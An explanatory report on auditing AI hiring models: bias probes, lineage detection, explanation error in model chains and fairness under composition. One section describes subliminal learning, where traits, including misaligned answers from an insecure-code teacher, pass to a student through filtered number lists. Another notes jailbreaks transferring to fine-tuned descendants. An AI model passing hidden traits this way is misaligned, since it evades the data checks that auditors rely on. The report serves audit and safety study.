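The absolute size of an internal difference can also be misleading. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) compared prompts that differed only in names associated with Black or White people, in a model that treated the two groups equally. The difference between the average activations grew from nearly 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-last. But it was only about 1 per cent of the size of the activations, both in the layer where it began to grow and where it peaked.

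Probes for bias can also fail on new kinds of text, as the truth probes did. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), bias probes separated artificial sentence pairs perfectly (AUROC 1.0) but scored only 0.55 to 0.75 on realistic text.

### Testing the decisions

An intrinsic score is most useful for deciding what to test. If model A strongly associates certain surnames or districts with unreliability, the auditor knows which details to vary in her test applications. A developer can also use an intrinsic score to check whether an attempt to remove a stereotype worked, though the score doesn't measure whether hiring became fairer. If a model's decisions look equal across groups but its activations differ, the auditor has a reason to try vaguer applications and other prompts, where the difference might affect its decisions.

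She also has to test the decisions themselves. If the surname makes little difference, an equivalence test is a good way to report that. Suppose she submits 500 applications twice, once with a majority surname and once with a minority one, and sets a limit of 0.02 on the average difference in score. If the average difference is 0.004 and the standard deviation of the differences is 0.08, the standard error is 0.08/√500, or about 0.0036. The 90 per cent confidence interval, which is usual for this test, runs from about −0.002 to 0.010. This is within the limit, so she can report that any average effect of the surname is smaller than 0.02. She should also count how many applicants moved across the 0.5 cut-off, because even a small change in score can reverse the decision for someone close to it.

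Model A could pass this test and still discriminate through postcodes, so the auditor also needs to compare the outcomes of real applicants from each group.

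## Can a derived model's ancestry and inheritance be measured?

An auditor can test model B's decisions without knowing where the model came from, but the logistics firm needs to know because faults can pass from a base model to the models made from it. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which prompts designed to break a base model's safeguards worked better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models did. If someone published such a prompt, the firm could not tell whether model B was at risk.

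### How developers make one model from another

| Method | What the developer does | What the new model keeps of the old weights |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Trains further on a small, chosen body of data | Nearly all, slightly changed |
| Continued pretraining | Trains further on a large body of text, such as computer code | The starting point, with larger changes |
| Quantisation | Stores each weight with fewer bits | Rounded versions |
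| Pruning | Deletes weights that seem unimportant | The remainder |
| Merging | Combines the weights of several models | A mixture |
| Distillation | Trains a student on a teacher's outputs | None of the teacher's |

Merging usually starts with several fine-tuned versions of the same base. If *B* is the base's weights and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are those of two fine-tuned versions, a common recipe is

*W* = *B* + λ₁(*W*₁ − *B*) + λ₂(*W*₂ − *B*)

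where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much of each version to include. If one weight is 0.50 in the base, 0.54 in the first version and 0.48 in the second, and both λs are 0.5, the merged weight is 0.50 + 0.02 − 0.01 = 0.51.

Records of model ancestry are poor. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, put the number of model repositories on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, at 2.9 million in July 2026. Uploaders can name the base model, but they don't have to, and nobody checks what they enter. In an earlier count by Horwitz and colleagues, more than 60 per cent of the site's models had no documented parent.

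### Scoring the records

One way to measure this problem is to score how well the records cover everyone and everything that contributed to a model. Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Transparency of Machine Learning Systems through Analysis of Contributions*, adapted such a score from manufacturing, where companies use it to rate how much they can see of their supply chains. A reviewer lists the contributors, such as a data source, the people who labelled the data and the engineer who trained the model. She then rates the information about each one from 1 to 4 for quantity, accuracy and freshness. A 4 for quantity means there is enough information to validate the contribution, and a 1 for freshness means nobody has ever updated it. The contributor's visibility is

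visibility = √(quantity × √(accuracy × freshness))

and the model's score is the average over all contributors.

*A Framework for Fostering Transparency in Shared Artificial Intelligence Models* (Barclay, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) applied this to a copy of GoogleNet, an image-recognition model, on a public website.

| Contributor | Quantity | Accuracy | Freshness | Visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
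| Original images from the web | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1.3 |
| Researchers who curated them | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3.2 |
| Developers who supplied the model | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3.1 |

For the curators, √(4 × 3) = 3.46 and √(3 × 3.46) = 3.2. The average of the three is about 2.6. The developers lost points on freshness because the link to the model's source no longer worked.

Like the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the score rates a model's documentation rather than the model itself. Omissions can also raise the score. If the reviewer had not known about the web images and had left them off the list, GoogleNet's score would have risen to 3.2. The ratings also depend on judgement. Barclay and colleagues' invented example of a poorly documented model scored 1.19 in 2019 and 1.31 in 2020 because they had raised its accuracy rating from 2 to 3.

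An average can also hide the one gap that matters. Suppose model B's vendor earned a 4 for documenting the purchased CVs and another 4 for documenting their curators, but the engineer's entry scored 1 because nobody recorded the base model. The average would be 3 out of 4. Barclay and colleagues recommend reviewing the base model separately first, which would expose the gap, but a reviewer must know what the base model is to do that.

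### The dispute over Reflection-70B

Records can also be wrong. In September 2024, Matt Shumer, chief executive of the startup HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, which he described as a fine-tuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and the best open model in the world. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* says that outside testers struggled to reproduce his benchmark results and that some people accused him of fraud. The Decoder's *World's best open source model falls short of promised performance* (2024) reports that the model did worse than Llama 3.1 70B in one comparison. Shumer replied that the upload had gone wrong and that the public weights were a mix of several models.

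Hugging Face's *Reflection Llama-3.1 70B*, the description of the replacement model released later, listed its parent as Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, Meta's chat version. In *Weight diff visualization*, a discussion started by yumemio, another user compared the first ten layers of the new weights with both Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and concluded that the model did look like Llama 3.1 70B Instruct with a LoRA adapter (a small set of extra weights).

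This is decent evidence about the replacement, although it covers only ten of the model's 80 layers. It doesn't show which model produced the original benchmark scores, since a company can test one set of weights and upload another. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that disputes like this have depended on someone with the right skills giving up a weekend to investigate. They and others have tried to turn such investigations into standard tests.

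### Comparing the weights

Training starts from random weights, so two models trained separately have almost unrelated weights at matching positions, even if their designs are identical. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. An analyst can therefore look for shared ancestry by listing both models' weights in the same order and calculating the cosine between the two lists. Bin Adil and Aamir found a cosine of 0.998 between Mistral 7B and a compressed copy, compared with 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape.

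Heavy training weakens this signal, so their tool, modelDNA, also compares the standard deviation of the attention weights (the ones that combine information from different words) in each layer. The analyst checks whether the two models' figures rise and fall together from layer to layer. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (2025) found nearly identical patterns across layers in Llama 3.1 70B and a version that NVIDIA had fine-tuned.

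The same paper used the method to question the origin of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE. The model's curve had a correlation of 0.927 with the curve of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 14B, but Huawei denied having derived its model from Qwen. Most pairs of models in the paper had correlations between 0.3 and 0.7, so a correlation of 0.6 would be ordinary, even though it might seem to suggest derivation when seen by itself.

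modelDNA combines four such signals into a probability that one model descends from another. It reports a match at 0.90 or above and calls anything from 0.50 to 0.90 suggestive. The tool needs public weights but reads only a sample of them, about 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that takes up 15 gigabytes, so a scan takes about two minutes on a laptop.

modelDNA can also estimate each parent's share in a merged model, because the merged weights are roughly a weighted average of the parents' weights. The maker of Monarch-7B published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30 for its three parents, and modelDNA estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. But the analyst has to supply the list of possible parents. When Bin Adil and Aamir left the true parent of a related model off the list, modelDNA assigned a share of 0.44 to one of that model's grandparents.

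*Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses both weights and behaviour to test whether one model was derived from another. The method subtracts the suspected child's weights from the parent's and adds the result to the weights the parent started from. This produces a third model, which represents what fine-tuning changed. It then gives all three models the same questions, and a small network trained on known model families predicts whether the child's and the third model's answers together account for the parent's.

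### Rebuilding a family tree from probabilities

Some companies let customers see the probabilities a model assigns to a text but not the model's weights. Ogawa and colleagues use these probabilities to work out which models are related and which came first. Fine-tuning a model on a task raises the probability it assigns to that task's training examples, and its later descendants tend to keep some of the increase.

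For each task, the analyst measures how much higher model *m*'s average log-probability per token is than model *f*'s. Call this difference δ. If *f* is the parent of *m*, one δ should be large, for the task that turned *f* into *m*, and the others should be near zero. The score for *f* as the parent is therefore

*s* = largest δ − max(second-largest δ, |smallest δ|)

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a base model on mathematics, then fine-tunes the result on writing summaries.

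| Proposed parent → child | δ for mathematics | δ for summaries | *s* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics model → summary model | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Base model → summary model | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Summary model → mathematics model | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The true parent has the highest score, and reversing parent and child makes the score negative. A program called TRACE-Edge then finds the tree with the highest total score.

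To use the method, an auditor has to know or estimate which model is at the root, and needs every model in the tree and a list of every task used in the fine-tuning. The method works much better if she has the actual training examples and not just similar ones.

### A set of possible ancestors

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, need only the models' outputs. They give the target and a pool of candidate ancestors up to 100,000 unfinished sentences and record how often each candidate's next word differs from the target's. The test then proceeds in rounds:

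1. Find the candidate closest to the target, relative to the average of the pool.
2. For each sentence, shuffle the results among the candidates, and repeat this 1,000 times to see how close the closest candidate would come by chance.
3. If chance produces a result at least that close no more than 5 per cent of the time, move the candidate into the set of possible ancestors and start again without it. Otherwise, stop.

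As the number of sentences grows, the chance that the set misses any true ancestor in the pool is mathematically guaranteed to fall to 5 per cent or less. The guarantee does not limit false accusations, since a set that named every candidate would also meet it. An auditor who wants to accuse someone of copying has to rely on the experiments instead.

### How often do the tests accuse the wrong model?

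| Test | Access needed | Correct results | False accusations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bin Adil and Aamir | Weights | Right parent for 13 of 13 models | 0 of 107 unrelated pairs |
| Shang and colleagues | Weights, including the parent's starting weights | 97–99% of related language models detected | 1–3% of unrelated pairs |
| Ogawa and colleagues | Probabilities, the root and the list of tasks | 74% of parents with the training examples, 56% with similar ones | Not tested on unrelated models |
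| Qiu and colleagues | Outputs | Both ancestors found among 50 candidates in 96% of cases | At most about 3 of 100 unrelated models |

Zero errors in 107 pairs is a good result, but the true error rate could still be as high as 2.8 per cent, even if the pairs were independent. Small error rates matter in a wide search. modelDNA's library contains 37 base models, so with an error rate of 1 per cent per comparison, 31 per cent of unrelated models would match at least one of them by mistake. One unrelated pair in the test reached a probability of 0.66, which the tool would label "suggestive".

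Qiu and colleagues avoid this build-up of errors by judging the whole pool together, and their error rate stayed low with larger pools. Even a low error rate could mean that most flagged models are not copies, if few of the models tested are. Suppose a website screened 10,000 models, of which 100 were unauthorised copies. If the test caught 97 per cent of the copies and wrongly flagged 3 per cent of the other models, it would flag 97 copies and 297 models that were not copies.

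Ogawa and colleagues' method assumes that every model belongs to the tree and gives every model except the root a parent, so it would give an unrelated model a parent too. Even among true relatives, 26 per cent of the parents it named were wrong with the training examples, and 44 per cent were wrong without them. Guessing would be wrong about 83 per cent of the time in most of the trees, so the method does better than chance, but an auditor should not accuse anyone on this basis. When the researchers had the weights, measuring the distances between models recovered every link, but not which model in each pair was the parent.

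The Reflection-70B dispute was over which Llama model it came from, since few people doubted that it came from the Llama family. Most of these experiments didn't test distinctions that fine. Bin Adil and Aamir left wrong parents from the right family out of their 107 pairs because such models really are related. Their tool still ranked the correct parent first every time, and it reports a tie when two relatives score within 0.03 of each other. Shang and colleagues tested whether their method could tell a direct parent from a more distant relative and scored 0.977 for Llama 3 models, where 0.5 is chance, but they used sibling models as stand-ins for grandparents. I would trust either test more to show that Reflection-70B descended from some Llama model than to identify which one.

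None of the four tests can identify an ancestor that the auditor did not include in the comparison. If model B's base came from a small company whose models are not in any library, a "no match" result would mean only that model B did not closely resemble the models she tried.

Distillation is harder to detect because the student shares no weights with its teacher. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool cannot detect it. Shang and colleagues, working with image classifiers, distilled the suspect model back into the suspected ancestor's architecture and compared the result with the ancestor. They detected 76 per cent of the best students and 36 per cent of the worst. They argue that a thief would want a good student, but even their best student was only 65 per cent accurate, against 90 per cent for the original.

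### Learning to love owls from lists of numbers

A teacher model can pass on traits to a student model trained on its outputs, even when those outputs do not appear to contain the traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They used a program to discard every answer that was not a plain list of numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining lists. When asked in many different ways to name its favourite animal, this student chose the owl more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for the original model. Fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

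Harmful traits also passed from teacher to student. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on insecure computer code, which made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, and then had it produce lists of numbers. They removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A student trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers to open-ended questions nearly 10 per cent of the time. The original model never did, and students of ordinary teachers did so less than 1 per cent of the time.

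The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student had different base models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did influence each other, but they share the same starting weights. Cloud and colleagues also proved a mathematical result that helps to explain this. In a simple version of it, further training changes the teacher's weights by Δ*ₜ*, which changes its outputs on some set of texts by about *J*Δ*ₜ*. Here *J* is a table of how sensitive each output is to each weight. A student that starts from the same weights and takes one small step towards imitating those outputs changes its own weights by

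Δ*ₛ* = η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ*ₜ*

where η is the size of the step and *J*ᵀ is *J* with its rows and columns swapped. It follows that

Δ*ₛ*·Δ*ₜ* = η‖*J*Δ*ₜ*‖² ≥ 0

so the student never moves in the opposite direction to the teacher, whatever the texts are about.

For example, suppose a teacher and a student both compute *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ and start with both weights at 0. Training moves the teacher's weights to (0.4, 0.2). The student is trained only on the input (1, 1), for which the teacher's output is 0.6, and one step with η = 0.5 moves the student's weights to (0.3, 0.3). The student's output for (1, 0), an input it was not trained on, rises from 0 to 0.3, close to the teacher's 0.4.

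The result covers one small step and does not predict how strong a trait will become. The argument does not apply if the student has different starting weights, because its outputs then depend on its weights in a different way.

The transfer also seems fragile. *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a small number of tokens where teachers with different preferences would have chosen differently. Excluding those tokens from training mostly removed the effect, and small changes such as rephrasing the prompts usually suppressed it. This makes accidental transfer less likely in a messy commercial dataset than in the original experiments, but a developer could not rely on messy data to prevent it.

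### Which sentences came from the teacher?

In *Where Did This Sentence Come From?*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025) traced, sentence by sentence, what student models had learned from a larger teacher model whose worked answers taught them to reason. They had the distilled model answer new questions, then calculated the probability that three models assigned to each sentence: the teacher, the student before distillation, and the distilled model. To compare sentences of different lengths, they took the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

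If all three probabilities are close, the sentence counts as shared. If the teacher's is clearly higher than the original student's, say 0.8 against 0.3, the sentence counts as the teacher's, and in the reverse case it counts as the student's. The remaining sentences were about equally likely under the teacher and the original student, but distillation changed their probability, usually by raising it. Liu and colleagues call these sentences boosted.

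In three open models, including two Qwen models that DeepSeek had trained by distillation, teacher and boosted sentences together made up more than 70 per cent of the output on average. Teacher sentences were most common near the start of an answer, where the model analyses the question and plans. In the two DeepSeek models, teacher sentences were more common in correct answers and boosted sentences were more common in wrong ones. Distillation had evidently strengthened some of the student's own bad tendencies as well as its good ones.

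A correlation with correct answers could arise simply because the teacher is better at the problems. Liu and colleagues therefore chose training answers that contained more teacher sentences. This raised average scores on four mathematics tests by 1.7 to 2.5 percentage points compared with random selection, so the label seems to identify something useful.

The method is less suitable for proving which model was the teacher. It requires a known teacher whose probabilities are available, and a sentence that is likely under DeepSeek's model may be just as likely under any other strong reasoning model. An auditor could check this by repeating the analysis with an unrelated model in the teacher's place. If the analysis attributed about as many sentences to that model, the labels would not identify DeepSeek's model as the teacher.

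The method might even detect a subliminal trait, but only if the auditor thought to ask about animals. The teacher with the owl preference would then give "owl" a much higher probability than the original student would.

### Why clean data cannot clear a derived model

Suppose another language model wrote the CVs that model B's vendor bought. The auditor reads all of them and finds no prejudice, false information or strange instructions. She has checked only one of the two things that made model B. The other is the base model, and reading the CVs can't show her what was already in its weights.

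Examining the training data alone is not enough to show whether a student model will inherit a trait from its teacher. Cloud and colleagues tried to detect the hidden traits in their data by asking language models to classify it and by putting the examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them, but neither method worked reliably. Better detectors may come along, but the same lists of numbers can give a trait to a student that shares the teacher's base model and have almost no effect on one that doesn't. A test that looks only at the lists must give the same result for both students, so it will be wrong about one of them.

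To judge the risk, the auditor has to know which model generated the CVs, what traits that model had, and whether it shared a base with model B. The lineage tests can help establish whether the two models share a base if she can get both sets of weights. If the vendor doesn't know who or what produced the CVs, she should record their origin as unknown and test model B's behaviour directly, including on subjects unrelated to hiring.

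## What happens to explanations and fairness when models are chained?

Models other than model B's ancestors can also affect the firm's applicants, because the firm may use model B as one step in a longer process. One program might read the scanned applications, another pick out each person's jobs and qualifications, model B score the result, and a further model rank the shortlist for interview. Each step might come from a different company. Even if every company tested its own product carefully, the firm would not know how the whole process treats applicants, and it might struggle to explain a rejection accurately.

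### A chain as a graph

Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, draw such systems as directed graphs. Each node is a model or a dataset, and each arrow runs from a component to something that depends on it. Their example of a hiring tool is a straight line:

text recognition → text extraction → candidate quality → hiring tool

The candidate-quality model is the hiring tool's parent because an arrow connects them directly. All three earlier models are the hiring tool's ancestors. An arrow can also represent training, in which case a fine-tuned model has two parents, the base model and the fine-tuning data. One graph can therefore record both a model's lineage and the models it works with. The graph can also contain loops, for example when a developer trains a new language model on CVs that an earlier version wrote.

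A company usually knows which models its product was built from directly but may know little about those models' ancestors. Hopkins and colleagues use the term "hidden interactions" for connections among the ancestors that the company cannot see. Suppose the firm buys another screening model to check model B's rejections, and each model rejects 10 per cent of suitable applicants. If their mistakes are independent, both models will reject only 1 per cent of suitable applicants. If both descend from the same base model and make identical mistakes, the figure is 10 per cent, and the firm will be far too confident when the two agree. A lineage test might reveal the shared base.

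Separating each component's contribution is also hard. Hopkins and colleagues compare an AI supply chain to a blended soup, in contrast to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when connected. For example, if one model triples a number and the next doubles it, the result is six times the input. The result would be the same if the first model doubled and the second tripled, so nobody could tell which model does what from the inputs and outputs alone. An auditor who can record the number passed between the models can tell. Inside a fine-tuned model, she has no equivalent point to inspect, because pretraining and fine-tuning have shaped the same weights.

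### Combining explanations from several companies

Suppose a rejected applicant asks the firm why. One common type of answer, a local linear explanation, lists how much the score would change if each detail of the application changed slightly:

*f*(*x* + *v*) ≈ *f*(*x*) + *w*₁*v*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

Here *x* is the application, *v* is a small change to it, and the slopes *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the explanation. LIME, a popular tool, estimates the slopes by running the model on many slightly altered copies of the application and fitting a straight line to the scores. The explanation is local because another applicant may have different slopes.

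The firm could run LIME on the whole chain, but this can take hundreds or thousands of queries for each explanation, and other companies may charge for every one. Hopkins and colleagues therefore assume that each company explains only its own model and passes the explanation on. The next company combines it with its own by the chain rule from calculus, which multiplies the slopes:

slope of the chain = slope of the company's own model × slope of everything before it

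If a year of experience raises the quality score by 0.5 points, and each quality point raises the hiring score by 0.04, then a year of experience raises the hiring score by 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. Real models have many inputs and sometimes many outputs, so companies multiply tables of slopes instead of single numbers. If a model has several parent models, companies add up the contributions through each parent.

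Multiplying the slopes also compounds their errors. If both companies overestimate their slope by 20 per cent, the combined slope is 0.6 × 0.048 = 0.0288, which is 44 per cent too high. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so a longer chain does not always give a worse explanation.

### How fast the error can grow

Hopkins and colleagues prove that the error in the final explanation can grow exponentially with the number of models in the chain. For a chain of *d* models,

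expected squared error ≤ *C*₃^(*d*−1) · *e* + *C*₄ · Σ *C*₃^(*τ*−1)

where the sum runs from *τ* = 1 to *d* − 1, and *e* is the expected squared error in the explanation of the model furthest upstream. The first term is that original error, which each later step can magnify. The second adds the new errors that the later companies make. With *C*₃ = 2, *C*₄ = 0.1 and *e* = 0.1, the bound rises quickly:

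| Models in the chain | Original error, magnified | Errors added later | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The proof shows where the constants come from:

*C*₃ = *C*₁ + *k*σ² and *C*₄ = *C*₂*k*σ²

*C*₁ is an upper limit on the square of how much any one model can magnify a change in its input, *C*₂ is an upper limit on the squared size of the true explanation, *k* is the number of outputs each model has, and σ² is the variance of the errors in each company's slopes. Setting *C*₁ = 1.9, *C*₂ = 1 and *k*σ² = 0.1 would give the values in the table, so most of the growth there would come from models that magnify changes.

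The growth is exponential only if *C*₃ is greater than 1. If it were 0.5, with the other numbers unchanged, the bound would never exceed 0.2, however long the chain. But models that shrink changes also shrink the true explanation, so the error may still grow as a share of that explanation.

Hopkins and colleagues call the bound tight, meaning that some chain reaches it. Their example reaches it exactly only when *C*₁ = 1, because otherwise the true explanation would change size at every step. With *C*₁ = 1, *C*₂ = 1 and *k*σ² = 0.1, *C*₃ is 1.1, and the bound is about 0.46 for four models and 1.6 for ten. The error still grows exponentially, but much more slowly than in the table.

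The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The chain has no branches.
- The models respond smoothly to small changes, and the changes used to estimate the slopes are vanishingly small.
- *C*₁ and *C*₂ apply to every model in the chain.
- Each company's errors are random, average zero and do not depend on anything upstream.

The proof also assumes that every model has the same number of outputs, but only to simplify the formula. The assumption about random errors is probably the least realistic, since companies that use the same tool with the same settings may make similar mistakes. If those mistakes were all in the same direction, the error could exceed the bound.

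### A simulation, and what it means for a rejected applicant

Hopkins and colleagues also tested experimentally whether errors grow, using trees of small neural networks in which each network received the original input and its parents' outputs. They varied the number of levels and the number of parents per network. Each synthetic "applicant" was a list of 12 random numbers, and a noisy formula determined the correct answer. In each of 50 trials, they explained the final network's output for 100 inputs both by running LIME on the whole tree and by combining separate explanations with the chain rule.

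They compared the two explanations with three measures. The cosine similarity between the explanations fell as the trees became deeper or wider, which means the explanations pointed in increasingly different directions. The mean squared difference between their slopes rose for the typical input and for the worst tenth of inputs, but not for the best tenth. The third measure, recourse error, is how much farther someone would have to move to change the decision if they followed the direction given by the combined explanation instead of the whole-tree explanation. It was consistently positive and also rose with depth and width.

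For a rejected applicant, this means extra effort. Suppose her quickest route to a score above 0.5 is ten months of a particular mix of training and work experience. If the slopes stay the same as she improves, she would need 10/*c* months to get there by following an explanation whose cosine similarity to the best direction is *c*. That is 12.5 months at 0.8 and 20 months at 0.5, while at zero the advice would never get her an interview.

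The simulation cannot show how large this effect would be for real people, because the 12 numbers did not stand for anything. The whole-tree explanation used as the standard was also an estimate. In the main results, LIME fitted 12 slopes to only 50 altered inputs, so errors in that explanation may account for some of the disagreement. They probably do not account for the whole trend, because LIME used the same number of altered inputs at every depth.

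Hopkins and colleagues conclude that where the law requires explanations, policymakers must either keep chains short and narrow or demand greater accuracy from upstream companies as chains grow. Another option is to base explanations on runs of the whole chain, but only for disputed decisions. If one run cost a cent, an explanation based on 1,000 runs would cost $10, which a firm could reasonably spend on each applicant who appeals.

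### Fairness constraints on a base model

Upstream companies can also affect fairness. A base model's developer might try to make it fair before anyone fine-tunes it, so that the models derived from it are fairer too. Hopkins and colleagues tested this approach with over 10,000 image classifiers that distinguished water birds from land birds. Water birds usually appear on water, so a model can use the background instead of the bird to classify the image. The researchers treated the background as the sensitive attribute, as ethnicity would be in hiring.

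They trained each base model to minimise its prediction error plus α times a measure of unfairness, so a larger α gives fairness more weight. They then fine-tuned it with the same kind of penalty, varying α and the definition of fairness at both stages. One definition was demographic parity, the comparison of average predictions used for model A.

Fine-tuning could undo the base model's fairness. For every upstream constraint, some of the fine-tuned models were about as unfair as those built on an unconstrained base. Even so, stronger upstream constraints made the best fine-tuned models less accurate at any given level of fairness. The choice of upstream constraint affected this trade-off more than the choice of downstream constraint did.

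A second theorem suggests why. Suppose fine-tuning keeps the base model's internal features φ₁ to φ_N and learns only new weights *r*₁ to *r*_N for combining them:

*f*(*x*) = *r*₁φ₁(*x*) + … + *r*_Nφ_N(*x*)

Let ε_p and ε_v be how much the outputs of the base and fine-tuned models depend on the attribute that the base developer chose to protect. Let η be how much dependence the downstream developer will tolerate on an attribute of her own choice. Then

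(ε_v/ε_p) · *C*₅ ≤ ‖*r*‖ ≤ η · *C*₆

To undo the upstream constraint, the downstream developer needs larger weights, which raises the minimum on the left. Her own constraint sets the maximum on the right, so she may be unable to undo the upstream constraint and still meet her own. *C*₅ and *C*₆ depend on the models, so nobody can use the inequality to predict the size of the trade-off.

The experiment probably overstates how much a base model restricts the models derived from it, because the researchers fine-tuned only the last layer. Retraining every layer could change the features too. For the firm, the more important result is that a fair base model does not guarantee a fair model B.

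### Fair parts and an unfair whole

A chain can be unfair even if every model in it passes a fairness test. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) gives an example with two groups that are equally qualified on average. Everyone in group 1 has a 0.75 chance of acceptance. In group 2, half have a 0.5 chance and half are certain to be accepted, which also averages 0.75. The table shows what happens when people apply twice and need only one acceptance, as with university applications. The last column extends the example to a hiring chain, in which an applicant must pass both stages. In both cases, the two decisions are independent.

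| | One decision | At least one acceptance in two | Both stages passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1, everyone | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.5625 |
| Group 2, lower half | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Group 2, upper half | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Group 2, average | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.625 |

The parity gap rises from zero to 0.0625 in both cases, but it favours group 1 in one and group 2 in the other. Dwork and Ilvento do not regard the university result as clearly unfair, because applying twice brought everyone's chances closer together. In the hiring chain, the chances moved further apart.

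The gap can be much larger if the decisions are not independent. Suppose the firm tests model B and the interview model separately on 200 suitable applicants from each group, and each model approves 100 from each group, giving both models a parity gap of zero. If 90 of the majority applicants pass both models but only 40 of the minority applicants do, the final approval rates are 45 and 20 per cent, a gap that can't be detected from each model's separate totals. This could happen if the models rely on different details that usually go together in one group but not in the other.

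Dwork and Ilvento also show that fair decisions about different things can produce unfair results when combined. In one example, a university's admissions office admits ten equally qualified students, and its financial aid office offers each a full package with the same probability *p*. Both offices treat the ten alike by their own standards, but two of the students can already pay and will attend regardless, while the other eight can attend only with probability *p*.

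Trying to correct an overall disparity can hide unfairness to a subgroup. Suppose shops outbid employers to advertise to new mothers, so women see fewer job advertisements than men. An employer could bid more to reach all women until both sexes saw its advertisements equally often. But the extra advertisements might all go to women without children, so the parity gap would be zero while new mothers still saw none.

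Conversely, components that look unfair separately can form a fair system. Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing components separately is not enough to determine whether the whole system is fair.

### Evidence from systems of language models

*Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) tested this with groups of three language models that discussed each case until they agreed. The models judged whether people earned over $50,000 or would default on a loan, and the researchers measured bias as the difference between the models' accuracy for men and for women. On the income task, three models with biases of 0.108 to 0.115 formed a system with a bias of 0.133 or 0.136, depending on the format of the discussion. Another three, with biases of 0.095 to 0.109, formed a system with a bias of 0.077 or 0.092, lower than that of any of the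 three alone.

These differences are small for a test on 488 people. With an accuracy of about 80 per cent, the standard error of each bias estimate is at least 0.036, although testing every system on the same people cancels some of the error. Across all the systems, discussion typically reduced the accuracy gap slightly, by about 3 per cent on the income task and 8 per cent on the loan task. Some measures of bias rose as much as tenfold in extreme cases, but a tenfold rise from a bias close to zero can still leave a system with little bias. The study is reasonable evidence that a system's bias is hard to predict from its parts, but not that systems are usually more biased than their parts.

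These models debated as equals, whereas in a chain each model works on the previous one's output. *The Emergence of Lab-Driven Alignment Signatures* (2026) describes experiments by Li, Gao and Wang in which bias grew as it passed along chains of models. When a chain mixed a reasoning model with a lighter one, bias still grew, at a rate between those of the two unmixed chains. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some models received deliberately biased instructions, and the final decisions shifted in ways that the models' separate behaviour did not explain. Adding a machine-learning system to settle the final decision helped, within limits.

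*Topic-Level Fairness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) argues that correcting one component can be enough to make the final output fair. It studies systems that look up documents before writing an answer, and reduces bias by changing only the component that reorders the documents. This is compatible with Dwork and Ilvento's result, since a developer still has to test the final output to know whether the correction worked.

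### Instructions from several companies

Companies can also affect one another's results without adding a model, through system prompts, which are instructions that a language model receives before the user's message. The model's provider may write one, and the company that builds an application can add its own. Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position is Power* that each party typically sees only its own instructions. For example, if model B's vendor had added an instruction to prefer people with no gaps in employment, the firm might see only that carers kept getting low scores.

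The researchers tested whether it matters where a model finds information about the user. They gave six commercial models from 2024 the user's identity, such as Christian or socialist, in either the system prompt or the user's message. The models then described 50 demographic groups, and another program rated how negative each description was. For each group, they measured bias as the difference between the highest and lowest negativity ratings across all user identities.

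Average bias was higher with the system prompt for five of the six models. The largest increase was 0.335, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while GPT-4o mini showed almost no difference (−0.003). In a separate test, the models ranked four cases by priority for something such as an organ transplant. Stating the user's identity in the system prompt usually moved the rankings further from those the models gave when no identity was stated.

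Position may not be the only cause. The system prompt also included an instruction to answer in a way that was true to the user's identity, while the user's message only stated the identity. That instruction could easily make a model describe centrists more harshly to a socialist. The experiment shows that a prompt hidden from the user can change how a model treats groups of people, but a fair test of position would need the same wording in both places.

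### Testing the parts and the whole

Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, use "cascade" for how effects build up as components interact. In their invented example, an employee tells a workplace chatbot that she feels overwhelmed. A database adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, a classifier labels the result a mental health crisis, and the company's server sends a crisis plan to the language model. Her passing complaint ends up as a formal report. Testing the language model alone would miss the problem, because its reply was appropriate to the plan it received. Testing the whole chatbot could reveal the unwanted report, but might not show which component caused it.

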